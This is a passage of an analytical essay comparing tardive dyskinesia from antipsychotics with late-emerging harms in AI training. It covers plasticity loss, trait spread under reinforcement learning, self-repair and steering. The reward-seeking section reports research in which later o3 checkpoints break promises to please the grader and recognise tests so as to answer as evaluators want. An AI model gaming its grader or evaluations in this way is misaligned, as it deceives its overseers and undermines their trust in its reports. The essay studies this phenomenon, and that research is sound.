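Reports of side effects provide a different kind of evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Medication-associated tardive dyskinesia risks in real-world pharmacovigilance*, analysed 9,390 reports of TD sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The median time from first dose to onset was 421 days for second-generation antipsychotics and 626 days for first-generation ones. They also fitted a Weibull curve to the onset times for individual drugs. In this model the risk at time *t* is proportional to

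*t*^(*k* − 1),

where *k* is the shape parameter. The risk falls with time if *k* is below 1, stays level if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Zhang and Li found a falling risk for risperidone, olanzapine, lurasidone, haloperidol and the antidepressant fluoxetine, and a level risk for all the other drugs they analysed. A latent period should have produced a rising risk, and they found it for none.

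This is weaker evidence against a latent period than it looks, because the database contains only reported cases of TD. Many patients stop a drug within months, which leaves few who could develop TD on it in later years. Onset times could therefore cluster early even if the risk rose for those who stayed on treatment.

Long median onset times don't establish a latent period either, because the median depends partly on how long patients are followed. Kim and colleagues say that TD usually begins after one to two years of continuous exposure. But a steady yearly risk with no latent period would also produce a median onset of about one year among cases found during two years of follow-up, and about two years among cases found during four.

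The time to onset varied widely between two patients taking aripiprazole. One woman developed jaw movements about four months after starting the drug. A 67-year-old man began wetting his lips constantly after about six years on it. He blamed chapped lips, and he and his doctors took another year to recognise the movements as tardive dyskinesia.

TD best fits a risk that accumulates with exposure and differs greatly between people, and late recognition adds to the delay. The evidence doesn't rule out a short latent period, perhaps of weeks, but there is little sign of a threshold reached only after years of treatment. Short trials miss TD mainly because they include too little exposure and their examiners aren't looking for it.

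### Continuous and intermittent use

If total exposure causes the harm, breaks in treatment should reduce it. Russo and colleagues studied this with metoclopramide, a drug for gastroparesis, a condition in which the stomach empties too slowly. The FDA has required a prominent warning about TD on the drug since 2009 and advises against taking it for more than 12 weeks.

The researchers used US pharmacy and medical claims from July 2018 to June 2024 to identify 1,360,196 people with at least two prescriptions for oral metoclopramide. About 10% were continuous users, whose prescriptions left no gap longer than seven days. The rest were intermittent users.

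| Group | Diagnosis required | Continuous use | Intermittent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | One claim for TD | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| All patients | Two claims for TD | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| Gastroparesis | One claim for TD | 0.77% | 0.55% |
| Gastroparesis | Two claims for TD | 0.43% | 0.25% |

Continuous users were about 1.4 to 1.7 times as likely to have a TD diagnosis, but the absolute difference was very small. When a diagnosis required two claims, the difference was 0.04 percentage points among all patients, or about one extra case per 2,500 continuous users. Among patients with gastroparesis, it was about one extra case per 556.

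The researchers say they counted TD within 12 months of the first prescription, yet they report median times to diagnosis of between 490 and 758 days, which can't both be true of the same cases. In three of the four groups, the median time to diagnosis also matches the median duration of treatment to the day, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. These problems weaken the claim that intermittent users had fewer cases despite longer treatment.

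The study also cannot separate the pattern of use from the amount. Someone who takes metoclopramide without a break usually takes more of it per month, and the researchers lacked detailed information on doses. They acknowledge that sicker patients may be more likely to take it continuously.

Claims data also miss many cases. In *Tardive and spontaneous dyskinesia incidence in the general population*, Merrill, Lyon and Matiaco (2013) used ten years of records from one US insurer. They found TD in 8.5 of every 1,000 people who had taken metoclopramide alone and 4.6 of every 1,000 who had taken antipsychotics alone. Trials that examined patients found several times the antipsychotic rate in a single year. Part of the difference may be because some of the insured people took the drugs only briefly, but many cases of TD were probably never diagnosed.

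Hauser and colleagues, however, list intermittent antipsychotic treatment among the risk factors for TD. One possible reason is that people who repeatedly stop and restart an antipsychotic differ from those who take it steadily, for instance because they have had more side effects. Another is that stopping reveals TD that the drug was suppressing, so doctors diagnose more of it. A third is that the interruptions themselves do harm, because they repeatedly restore dopamine signaling in a brain that has adapted to the drug blocking it.

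The first two explanations are compatible with the metoclopramide result, but the third is harder to reconcile with it. The studies differ in drugs, doses and patients, so neither finding refutes the other. For AI, switching an intervention off from time to time is therefore not obviously safer than leaving it on, and developers would have to test both schedules.

### How to count exposure in AI models

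Months on the drug are a reasonable measure of a patient's exposure, but calendar time is a poor measure for an AI model, because a model that sits unused for a year doesn't change. The natural unit is the step (one adjustment of the weights) in training, and the interaction for a deployed system with a memory.

Cursor's five-hour cycle for retraining Composer would produce about 1,750 versions in a year if it ran without a break. With recorded data and enough computing power, a developer could run the same number of updates far faster. A latent period of a million training steps might take weeks, and the developer could repeat the experiment from the same starting checkpoint. Medical researchers can't speed up a patient's years on a drug or return the patient to the starting point.

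When a model learns from live use, each version affects what users do next, and their reactions become training data for the next version. A simulation can speed up this process only if its simulated users react as real ones would. Real users may still take a long time to trust a model or learn to get around its restrictions.

A model that never changes can still cause late harm in the accumulating sense. Suppose it makes a dangerous error in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including the error, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce it about once a day. The test resembles the six-week drug trial, with conversations in place of patient-years, but unlike in TD, nothing accumulates inside the model.

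### Learning that wears out

The best-known case of long training damaging a neural network is loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks kept most of their weights from one task to the next. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler linear classifier achieves. With some settings, accuracy rose before it declined.

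This is the accumulating kind of late harm, since the decline built up over many tasks. Where accuracy rose at first, a short experiment would have misleadingly suggested that continued training was helping. The experiments used small networks by current standards, and resetting a small number of little-used units during training preserved the networks' ability to learn.

In the same year, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms. Fixing just one was not always enough, but combining two standard techniques worked well across a range of tasks. One keeps the activity within each layer at a stable scale, and the other keeps the weights small. Many large language models already use versions of both, so they may be less vulnerable than the networks Dohare and colleagues tested.

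*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in language models. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint with about 30% more pre-training scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

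More pre-training helps up to some point and then starts to hurt. Springer and colleagues explain this apparent threshold by gradual changes in the model. As pre-training continues, the model's performance becomes steadily more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning does more damage, while each extra token brings less benefit. Eventually the added damage exceeds the added benefit, and the overall result gets worse.

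The harm is also recognized late, because the model can keep improving on ordinary tests during pre-training and the harm shows only when somebody fine-tunes it. This loosely parallels the higher rate of TD among older patients, since in both cases the same treatment does more harm to a system with a longer history, though the parallel doesn't suggest a shared cause.

Both effects make a model less able to learn, or less capable after fine-tuning. Neither involves suppressing a behaviour, so they support a general worry about long training more than the analogy with D2 blockers.

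### Reward-seeking in successive checkpoints

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to aim for what its grader, the automatic scoring system, rewards instead of what its developers or users want. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what developers or users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task, while company leaders preferred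 honesty; the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. A second set of tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to side with the grader against users or company leaders also rose on average during training in these tests. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that the model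 had simply become more impressionable.

The honesty test compares only two checkpoints, so it cannot show whether the increase was steady or sudden. The style tests cover more checkpoints and suggest a gradual rise, although its strength varied between evaluations. The change is therefore late mainly because it builds up gradually. There is also a high risk of recognising it late, because a reward-seeking model can score well on ordinary safety tests. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised even tests for reward-seeking and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators wanted.

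The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 forum post, vigji describes trying to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, which suggests that it depends on the model or on the kind and amount of training. But this was a project for a training course, and one negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 findings.

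Reward-seeking is a closer parallel to TD than loss of plasticity is, because it is an unwanted change in behaviour that grows with continued training. But the training was meant to make the model more capable, so the study doesn't show that a safety measure causes reward-seeking.

### How a rare trait can spread

Two groups have recently published mathematical accounts of how such traits grow. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning follows a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A trait that the reward does not target can still spread if it tends to occur in responses that score well, which the researchers call hitchhiking. Their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models during training.

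A simplified version shows why the timing matters. Suppose that a share *q* of a model's responses has some trait. One training step multiplies the probability of those responses by *a* on average, and of all the others by *b*. The share then changes by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

If *q* is zero, the trait cannot grow. If *q* is very small, the trait grows slowly even when training favours it, because so few responses have it. Growth is fastest when about half of the responses have the trait.

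If a trait starts in one response in 10,000 and each step raises its odds by 1%, it takes about 460 steps to reach 1% of responses, another 460 to reach 50%, and another 460 to reach 99%. The pressure in favour of the trait is the same at every step, but on a graph its spread looks like a long latent period followed by a sudden rise.

In this example, evaluators could test more responses instead of testing for longer. At step 300, a sample of 100 responses has only an 18% chance of containing the trait, but a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain it. The evaluators would still need to know what to look for. Real training is less regular than this, because an adjustment that favours one response affects others, and the pressure on a trait can change as the model improves.

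Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a second framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers have tested it on several models and training set-ups.

This theory describes how traits grow, but it doesn't by itself imply that harm will appear late. How late it appears depends on how rare the trait is at the start and how strongly training favours it. A true threshold is also possible, but it may depend on something other than training time. The forum post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking dominates once training is varied enough, and the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be. If real models behave this way, a developer could cross the threshold by adding new kinds of task, without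 training for longer.

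## How a system adapts to a sustained block

Premise 4 of the argument from TD, that the movements arise because the striatum adapts to a long block, is the least secure of the medical premises. Owens (2018), in *Tardive dyskinesia update*, reviews five theories of the cause and finds none compelling. Three have the most bearing on AI: D2 receptors become supersensitive, the connections from the cortex to the striatum change for the long term, or toxic by-products of dopamine damage cells. The first two are forms of adaptation, as premise 4 requires, but toxic damage is not.

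### Supersensitive D2 receptors

In 1970 the neurologist Harold Klawans and the pharmacologist Arvid Carlsson independently proposed that supersensitivity to dopamine causes TD. They drew an analogy with levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that the body converts into dopamine. People who take it for years often develop involuntary movements that look like TD. If extra dopamine causes those movements, an excessive response to ordinary amounts might cause TD.

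The theory has four steps:

1. The drug occupies most D2 receptors, so dopamine has less effect on the cells of the indirect pathway, which restrains movement.
2. Those cells compensate by making more D2 receptors, or by responding more strongly to each one.
3. Dopamine acting on the unblocked receptors now inhibits the indirect pathway too much.
4. With too little restraint, unwanted movements break through.

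This would explain why TD often worsens when a patient stops the drug and why a higher dose can suppress it.

Much of the evidence comes from animals. *Alterations of Dopamine D2 Receptors and Related Receptor-Interacting Proteins in Schizophrenia* (Oda, Kanahara and Iyo, 2015) cites many studies in which antipsychotics increased the number of D2 receptors. These receptors can switch between a state that binds dopamine tightly and one that binds it weakly, and the number in the tight-binding state may matter more than the total. Seeman and colleagues found that a dose that occupied up to 70% of D2 receptors in the striatum roughly doubled the number in the tight-binding state.

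The evidence from patients is much weaker. Joseph and colleagues report that meta-analyses of brain scans and post-mortem studies found only small and inconsistent increases in receptors. Oda and colleagues give average increases of 5.8 to 12% in some scanning studies, moderate increases in others, and about 40% in post-mortem brains. These studies mostly compared people with schizophrenia to healthy people, or treated patients to untreated ones, so they don't show whether patients with TD have more receptors than patients without it.

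A rough calculation suggests that such increases are too small to restore a normal dopamine signal. Suppose a drug occupies 70% of D2 receptors and the signal is proportional to the number left free. Before any adaptation, the signal is 30% of normal. With 12% more receptors it rises to 34%, with 40% more to 42%, and with twice as many to 60%. The number of receptors would have to more than triple to bring the signal back to normal. Yet TD often appears while patients are still taking the drug, so extra receptors can't be the whole explanation. Each receptor may also respond more strongly, the brain may release more dopamine, or something beyond the receptor may change.

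The timing also fits the theory poorly, because receptor numbers rise within weeks, while TD usually takes months or years to appear and can then last for years. *Accumbens D2-MSN hyperactivity drives antipsychotic-induced behavioral supersensitivity* (Kruyer, Parrilla-Carrero et al., 2021) cites a study that found raised D2 levels in five of nine patients two weeks after they stopped treatment, with no correlation between receptor levels and symptoms. In other studies, most patients had normal levels four to six months after stopping. The theory also doesn't explain why only a minority of patients develop TD. Genetic studies haven't resolved this, since only some of the genetic regions linked to TD relate to dopamine or to how the body processes the drugs, according to Joseph and colleagues.

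### Six months of haloperidol in rats

A recent animal experiment found the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *Co‐Expression of Tardive Dyskinesia and Drug‐Induced Parkinsonism in Rats*, Kinoshita, Nishijima and colleagues (2025) injected 14 rats with slow-release haloperidol, a first-generation antipsychotic, and seven others with a placebo, every three weeks for 27 weeks. As a stand-in for TD, they counted "vacuous chewing movements", in which a rat chews with nothing in its mouth.

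All 14 treated rats developed the movements. By the end, eight rats made at least eight movements per two minutes, which the researchers classed as severe, and six made fewer. D2 and D1 receptor protein in the striatum had fallen in both groups. A chemical marker of the indirect pathway also fell in both groups, while a marker of the direct pathway fell only in the severe group. The direct pathway may therefore be involved in TD too, although the supersensitivity theory concerns the indirect one.

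Kinoshita and colleagues point out that the amount of a protein is not a measure of how sensitive the cells are, since a receptor has to be in the right place to respond. The timing of the measurement may also matter. Oda and colleagues cite rat studies in which D2 numbers barely changed during treatment and then climbed over the week after it ended. Kinoshita's rats died three weeks after their last injection, when the next would have been due, so they had probably never been free of the drug. One behavioural result even fits supersensitivity, since the treated rats that explored more, and so had milder parkinsonism, also chewed more.

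The chewing is an imperfect model of TD. It began in the first week and affected every treated rat, whereas TD takes longer to appear and affects a minority of patients. Blanchet, Parent and colleagues (2012), in *Relevance of animal models to human tardive dyskinesia*, also describe the chewing as impermanent. A theory that fully explained the chewing might therefore still fail to explain why TD appears late and persists.

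### D3 receptors in monkeys

Monkeys offer a closer comparison, and work on them implicates the D3 receptor, a close relative of D2 that many D2 blockers also bind to. *A Focused Update on Tardive Dyskinesia* (2020) describes a primate experiment in which animals with dyskinesia had many more D3 receptors in the striatum, but not more D2 receptors. Animals that received the drug but did not develop dyskinesia showed no increase in D3 receptors.

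*Dopamine D3 Receptor Plasticity in Parkinson's Disease and L-DOPA-Induced Dyskinesia* reports that rats, mice and monkeys with levodopa dyskinesia also have more D3 receptors, and that the increase in the putamen, a part of the striatum, correlates with the dyskinesia. But a correlation can't show whether the receptors cause the movements or the movements change the receptors. In people, a scanning study that Oda and colleagues cite found no increase in D3 receptors or tight-binding D2 receptors in patients with schizophrenia. It compared them with healthy people, so it is not a direct test either. A better test would scan patients on similar drugs, some with TD and some without.

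The monkey work also raises the possibility that TD results from too little adaptation. Blanchet, Hernandez and colleagues (2018), in *Abnormal signaling along the non-canonical molecular cascade...*, studied a chain of signals inside cells that helps control the response to dopamine. One enzyme in the chain, GRK6, tags D2 receptors that dopamine has activated, which causes the cell to turn down their signal. TD may arise in animals whose GRK6 level does not rise in response to the drug. A 2017 paper from the same group linked the disorder to "deficient striatal adaptation".

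Owens suggests that in patients, too, the motor systems have probably been "disrupted, but compensated, for a very long time" by the time TD becomes visible. On this view, most patients escape TD because their brains adapt well, and the movements appear when the adaptation fails. Premise 4 would then need rewriting, because a greater ability to adapt would lower the risk of harm rather than create it.

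### Lasting changes in connections

Besides receptors, synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, can also change. The cortex sends signals to the striatum through a huge number of them, and each can become stronger or weaker with use, depending partly on dopamine. If a movement turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the active synapses in the direct pathway and makes the movement more likely. If it turns out worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens synapses in the indirect pathway and makes the movement less likely.

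Shi, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing "bad memories"*, use this mechanism to explain drug-induced parkinsonism. A cell whose D2 receptors are blocked reacts as if dopamine were missing. Each time the patient makes a movement, the synapses that restrain that movement grow stronger, so the brain in effect learns not to make it. Shi and colleagues call this "use it and lose it". In mice, D2 blockade caused a gradual, long-lasting decline in motor performance, and a drug that counteracts this synaptic strengthening protected against the decline. The theory also fits the persistence of parkinsonism, which can last for weeks or months after a patient stops the drug.

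They explain levodopa dyskinesia as the reverse. In advanced Parkinson's disease, most of the cells that release dopamine at the right moments have died. Other cells convert levodopa to dopamine but release it at the wrong times, which reinforces movements unrelated to the task at hand. In one mouse study, activating a particular group of direct-pathway cells produced dyskinesia without levodopa, and silencing them relieved it. *Understanding and Prevention of "Therapy-" Induced Dyskinesias* adds that patients with the disorder may have lost "synaptic forgetting", the ability to weaken connections that are no longer useful.

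By itself, the mechanism that Shi and colleagues describe predicts that a D2 blocker will cause too little movement, whereas TD causes too much. In *Tardive dyskinesia is caused by maladaptive synaptic plasticity*, Teo, Edwards and Bhatia (2012) proposed how this mechanism could lead to TD. As Owens explains their hypothesis, D2 receptors first become supersensitive, which distorts learning at nearby synapses. The brain then stores faulty motor programs and fails to suppress them.

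This would remove a major difficulty for the supersensitivity explanation, because a small, temporary change in receptors could leave a lasting change in connections, and the faulty programs might remain after a patient's receptors returned to normal. Joseph and colleagues cite evidence that D2 blockers disturb synaptic learning even in healthy people, but they caution that similar disturbances occur in many brain disorders. Cerasa, Fasano and colleagues (2014), in *Maladaptive Plasticity in Levodopa-Induced Dyskinesias and Tardive Dyskinesias*, treat the two dyskinesias together. Owens is more careful, saying that comparisons show "similarity, not identity". He calls the hypothesis of Teo and colleagues elegant but unvalidated, and thinks it may fit dystonia better than the usual movements of TD.

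Kruyer and colleagues showed that animals can become behaviourally supersensitive without having more D2 receptors. They gave mice haloperidol for two weeks, waited a week and then gave them cocaine. The mice became much more active than mice that had received neither drug before, and about as active as mice on their second dose of cocaine. Their D2 levels hadn't changed, but the receptors inhibited cells less effectively. Excitatory signals to D2 cells in the nucleus accumbens, at the base of the striatum, had grown stronger. When the researchers artificially restored inhibition in those cells, the exaggerated response to cocaine disappeared.

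The experiment lasted only weeks and measured a response to cocaine, so it is indirect evidence about TD. On the usual account, more excitable cells in the indirect pathway should reduce movement, whereas TD causes involuntary movement. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a drug can change connections in a way that lasts at least a week after the drug is gone.

Of the theories of TD, this one has the closest counterpart in AI, because training a network also strengthens and weakens connections. But the danger it suggests is a distorted learning signal, which can do damage even when the network isn't compensating for a block. Composer's broken tool calls are a small example, since Cursor's scoring at first failed to penalize them.

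### Oxidative damage and other theories

The oxidative theory starts from the same block but involves no learning. When a drug blocks D2 receptors, dopamine cells release and recycle more dopamine. Breaking down the dopamine produces hydrogen peroxide and other reactive chemicals, which may damage cell membranes and eventually kill some of the cells that normally restrain movement.

*Hyperoside Stabilizes Redox–Mitochondrial–Inflammatory Networks in a Haloperidol-Induced Tardive Dyskinesia–Like Model* (Tseng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week test of the theory in 48 rats. Haloperidol caused chewing movements and signs of chemical damage in the striatum, and the plant compound hyperoside reduced both. A drug that disabled one of the cells' main antioxidant defences cancelled hyperoside's benefit. When the researchers gave that drug with haloperidol but without hyperoside, the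 chemical damage got worse and the movements did not. The movements may already have been near their maximum. If they weren't, the result suggests that the amount of damage doesn't determine the severity of the movements.

Several randomized trials, with just over 260 patients in total, suggested that the antioxidant vitamin E helps, but Owens reports that systematic review did not confirm the benefit. *Ginkgo biloba for Tardive Dyskinesia and Plasma MnSOD Activity* describes vitamin E as ineffective and no longer recommended. These results count against antioxidants as a treatment more than against the theory, because an antioxidant can't bring back dead cells. The right way to test the theory would be to give patients an antioxidant before TD appears. Owens mentions weak, unreplicated evidence that early vitamin E slows the disorder's progress.

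Two other theories have had less attention. In one, large cells that release acetylcholine fail from overactivity. They make up only 1 to 2% of the striatum's cells but branch very widely. Dopamine normally restrains them, so a long block might leave them overactive. The other theory attributes some types of TD to overactivity in the cells that release dopamine and noradrenaline. Beta-blockers, which block some of the effects of noradrenaline, would be a simple test of that idea, but Owens says researchers have neglected it.

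These theories are compatible, since damage to some cells could make it harder for others to correct faulty connections. There is good evidence that D2 blockers change the striatum in several ways, but much weaker evidence about which of those changes produces TD.

### Supersensitivity psychosis

In 1978 Chouinard and colleagues proposed that a long block makes the systems involved in psychosis supersensitive, as it may do to the movement system. In the resulting supersensitivity psychosis, an antipsychotic would gradually lose its effect, the patient would need ever higher doses, and psychosis would return quickly whenever the dose fell.

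The idea is a useful test of the argument from TD because it applies the same reasoning to a much more similar case. The drug, the receptor and the brain stay the same, and only the function changes. Potkin, Kane and colleagues (2020) compared several of the idea's predictions with the evidence in *The neurobiology of treatment-resistant schizophrenia*.

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Patients relapse faster after stopping if their treatment was longer | Relapses look similar after longer and shorter treatment |
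| Stopping abruptly causes more relapses than stopping gradually | A meta-analysis found no difference |
| Resistance grows with years of treatment | Positive symptoms generally decline with age |
| Patients need higher doses over time | A relapse needed a higher dose than the first episode, but a worsening illness could also explain this |

About 18% of patients on long-acting injections relapse within a year, even though they can't be skipping tablets. Potkin and colleagues count this against the hypothesis, but patients would also relapse if the drug were losing its effect.

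Oda and colleagues make the case in favour. They examined 147 patients whose schizophrenia had resisted treatment and found that 72% had at some point shown a sign of supersensitivity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because TD was one of the three signs that counted, and 44% of the patients had it. Counting TD assumes that it has the same cause as supersensitivity psychosis, which is part of what the study would need to show. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured D2 receptors during an episode of supersensitivity psychosis or demonstrated the condition in humans.

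Rats seem to lose their response to antipsychotic drugs. In *A dopaminergic mechanism of antipsychotic drug efficacy, failure, and failure reversal*, Amato, Canneva and colleagues (2018) found that haloperidol reduced amphetamine-induced hyperactivity after six days of treatment, but not after 14. In a separate group of four rats, the drug still occupied about 69% of dopamine D2 receptors on day 14, so the block had not failed. Dopamine levels in the striatum had fallen, and a drug that slows the removal of dopamine restored haloperidol's effect. The rats had adapted to a sustained block, but they showed no clear signs of abnormal movement.

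After more than 40 years, psychiatrists still disagree about whether the explanation for tardive dyskinesia also applies to another function of the same brain. Applying it to AI models, which have no D2 receptors, is a much larger step and needs at least as much evidence of its own.

### Whether the benefit and the harm can be separated

Ordinary antipsychotics seem to cause TD through D2 blockade, the same action that relieves psychosis. Metoclopramide causes a nearly identical disorder in people who don't have schizophrenia, so D2 blockade can cause this kind of harm without the illness. Clozapine relieves psychosis at a lower D2 occupancy than most antipsychotics and also carries a lower risk of TD, although Owens says the size of this advantage is unclear.

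Whether a drug causes TD may depend on how it reduces dopamine's effect. According to *Therapeutic Perspective on Tardive Syndrome with Special Reference to Deep Brain Stimulation*, reserpine and tetrabenazine do not cause tardive disorders. These drugs lower how much dopamine cells can release, so D2 receptors also get less stimulation. If reduced stimulation alone were enough to cause TD, these drugs should cause it too. Perhaps the harm depends on a drug occupying the receptor. Or perhaps these drugs suppress the movements they would otherwise cause, since doctors use tetrabenazine and its relatives to treat TD.

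Xanomeline-trospium, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved for schizophrenia in September 2024, relieves psychosis without blocking D2 receptors. Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which normally respond to acetylcholine, and probably calms the dopamine system indirectly. Trospium reduces xanomeline's side effects outside the brain. The drug's success shows that treating psychosis doesn't require blocking D2 receptors, the action most closely linked to TD. The main trials lasted five weeks, so they couldn't rule out late harm.

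If an intervention on an AI model turned out to cause late harm, the developer would likewise need to know whether the harm came from achieving the goal, such as fewer dangerous answers, or from the method used to achieve it. A different method might avoid the harm, but it would need its own long-term testing.

### A toy model of rebound

A very small learning system shows what adaptation to a block requires. Its output is *a* − *b*, where *a* is a number that it learns and *b* is a block that somebody imposes from outside. Training pulls the output towards a target of 1. At each step, the system changes *a* by a tenth of the remaining error:

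new *a* = *a* + 0.1 × [1 − (*a* − *b*)].

At first *a* is 1 and there is no block, so the output is exactly on target. Then somebody sets *b* to 0.6, keeps it there for 22 steps, and removes the block.

| Moment | *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Block switched on | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| After 22 steps with the block | 1.54 | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| Block removed | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
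| After 22 more steps | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

The error starts at 0.6 and shrinks by a tenth at each step, so after *n* steps it is 0.6 × 0.9^*n*. By step 22 the block appears to have almost stopped working. It is as strong as ever, but the learned part has grown to cancel it almost entirely. Removing the block leaves that growth in place, so the output jumps to 54% above its original level.

The rebound occurs only if learning continues during the block and the learning target opposes the block. If the target were 0.4 instead of 1 while the block was on, there would be no error to correct, so *a* would stay at 1 and the output would return to 1 when the block ended. A model with frozen weights meets neither condition, so its output would stay at 0.4 during the block and return to 1 immediately afterwards.

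The speed of withdrawal also matters. Lowering the block by 0.01 per step over 60 steps, while learning continues, makes the output peak at about 1.10 instead of 1.54. The toy model therefore predicts that gradual withdrawal is much safer, but the meta-analysis of relapses did not confirm this for psychosis.

The toy model also differs from TD in important ways. TD often appears during treatment, but the model's output never rises above the target while the block is on. Every run rebounds by the same amount, whereas most patients never develop TD. The rebound also fades with further training, so the model gives no reason to expect permanent harm. If learning stopped as soon as the block ended, the excess would last, but restoring the old value of *a* would correct it at once.

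A product that learns from its users could meet both conditions. Suppose a developer adds a filter that cuts long answers short, users give higher scores to fuller answers, and the developer keeps retraining the model on those scores. The model might learn to put more into each answer to make up for the cuts. If the developer later removed the filter, the answers could be much longer than before. A scoring system that also rewarded short answers would prevent this, because the training target would no longer conflict with the filter. These predictions come from the toy model, and large models could behave differently.

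### Self-repair inside language models

Language models can also compensate for a disruption without learning anything. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a language model and found that another layer often compensated for some of the loss. Attention layers carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers also found that some late layers normally lower the probability of the model's most likely next word.

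Surprisingly, this self-repair happened in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious reason for the remaining parts to learn to cover for missing ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete, varied from one text to the next, and sometimes exceeded the missing part's original effect.

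Self-repair resembles the brain's compensation for a drug, but it works on a much shorter timescale. It happens within a single pass through the network and changes no weights. A layer that has compensated a million times is therefore the same as one that never has, and when the researchers switch the disabled part back on, the model works exactly as before. From the first use, self-repair could make an intervention weaker than its designers expect, but it can't cause harm that builds up over months.

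### Preventative steering

One training method deliberately uses adaptation. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as flattery. Researchers find a persona vector by comparing the model's average activity when it shows the trait with the average when it doesn't. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, and adding it strengthens the trait.

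Fine-tuning can give a model an unwanted trait if the training data contain examples of it. Preventative steering tries to limit this by adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning, although subtracting it may seem more obvious. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this can work because the vector already supplies the trait, so the weights don't need to change in that direction to fit the data. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the model should have less of the trait than it would have otherwise.

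The toy model gives the same result with the signs reversed. Suppose a model starts with none of the trait and the data pull it towards a level of 1. Without steering, long enough training brings the weights to 1. If the developer adds 0.6 by steering during training, the weights need to supply only 0.4, which is the level that remains when the steering ends.

The same arithmetic suggests that subtracting the vector during training, the more intuitive approach, could make the trait stronger. If the developer subtracted 0.6 while training on the same data, the weights would have to produce a trait level of 1.6 to fit the data. The model would seem to have a trait level of 1 during training, then jump to 1.6 when the steering was removed. Real networks have many other ways to fit their data, so the jump could be smaller or absent. Researchers could check by fine-tuning three copies of one checkpoint,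 one with the vector added, one with it subtracted and one without it, then measuring the trait in each with the steering off.

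## Harm hidden by the treatment that causes it

Masking occurs when the treatment that causes a harm, or another treatment, suppresses the harm's visible signs. It can look exactly like a cure while the treatment lasts. It differs from tolerance, in which a treatment gradually loses its effect.

| | Signs during treatment | Signs after treatment stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | Disappear | Stay away |
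| Masking | Disappear or lessen | Return, sometimes more strongly |
| Tolerance | Lessen, then return although the dose is the same | Remain or get worse |

### Why a lower dose can reveal TD

Suppose a patient's striatum has become supersensitive, so that dopamine has twice its normal effect at each free D2 receptor. The strength of the signal, relative to normal, is then

2 × (1 − occupancy).

At 70% occupancy the signal is 0.6, which is too weak to cause excess movement. At 50% it is normal, at 40% it is 1.2, and without the drug it is 2. A patient on a full dose could therefore show no TD until the doctor lowers the dose. Raising the dose again would hide the movements.

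This formula fits real patients only loosely, since many have visible TD on a full dose. Masking can occur even if supersensitivity is the wrong explanation for TD, because a D2 blocker reduces movement whatever the underlying fault is.

Masking can mislead a doctor who raises the dose, because the movements lessen while the patient gets more of the drug that probably caused them. Switching to another antipsychotic can also reveal TD, as Read (2022) notes in *The experiences of 585 people when they tried to withdraw*. Surveys of patients on treatment probably miss some cases because of masking.

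### Movements that fade and movements that stay

Involuntary movements that first appear after a patient stops a D2 blocker may be one of two disorders. *Withdrawal Dyskinesia Associated With Aripiprazole in a Child* distinguishes covert dyskinesia, a usually permanent disorder that the drug was masking, from withdrawal dyskinesia, which goes away by itself. Most dyskinesia from antipsychotics in children is withdrawal dyskinesia.

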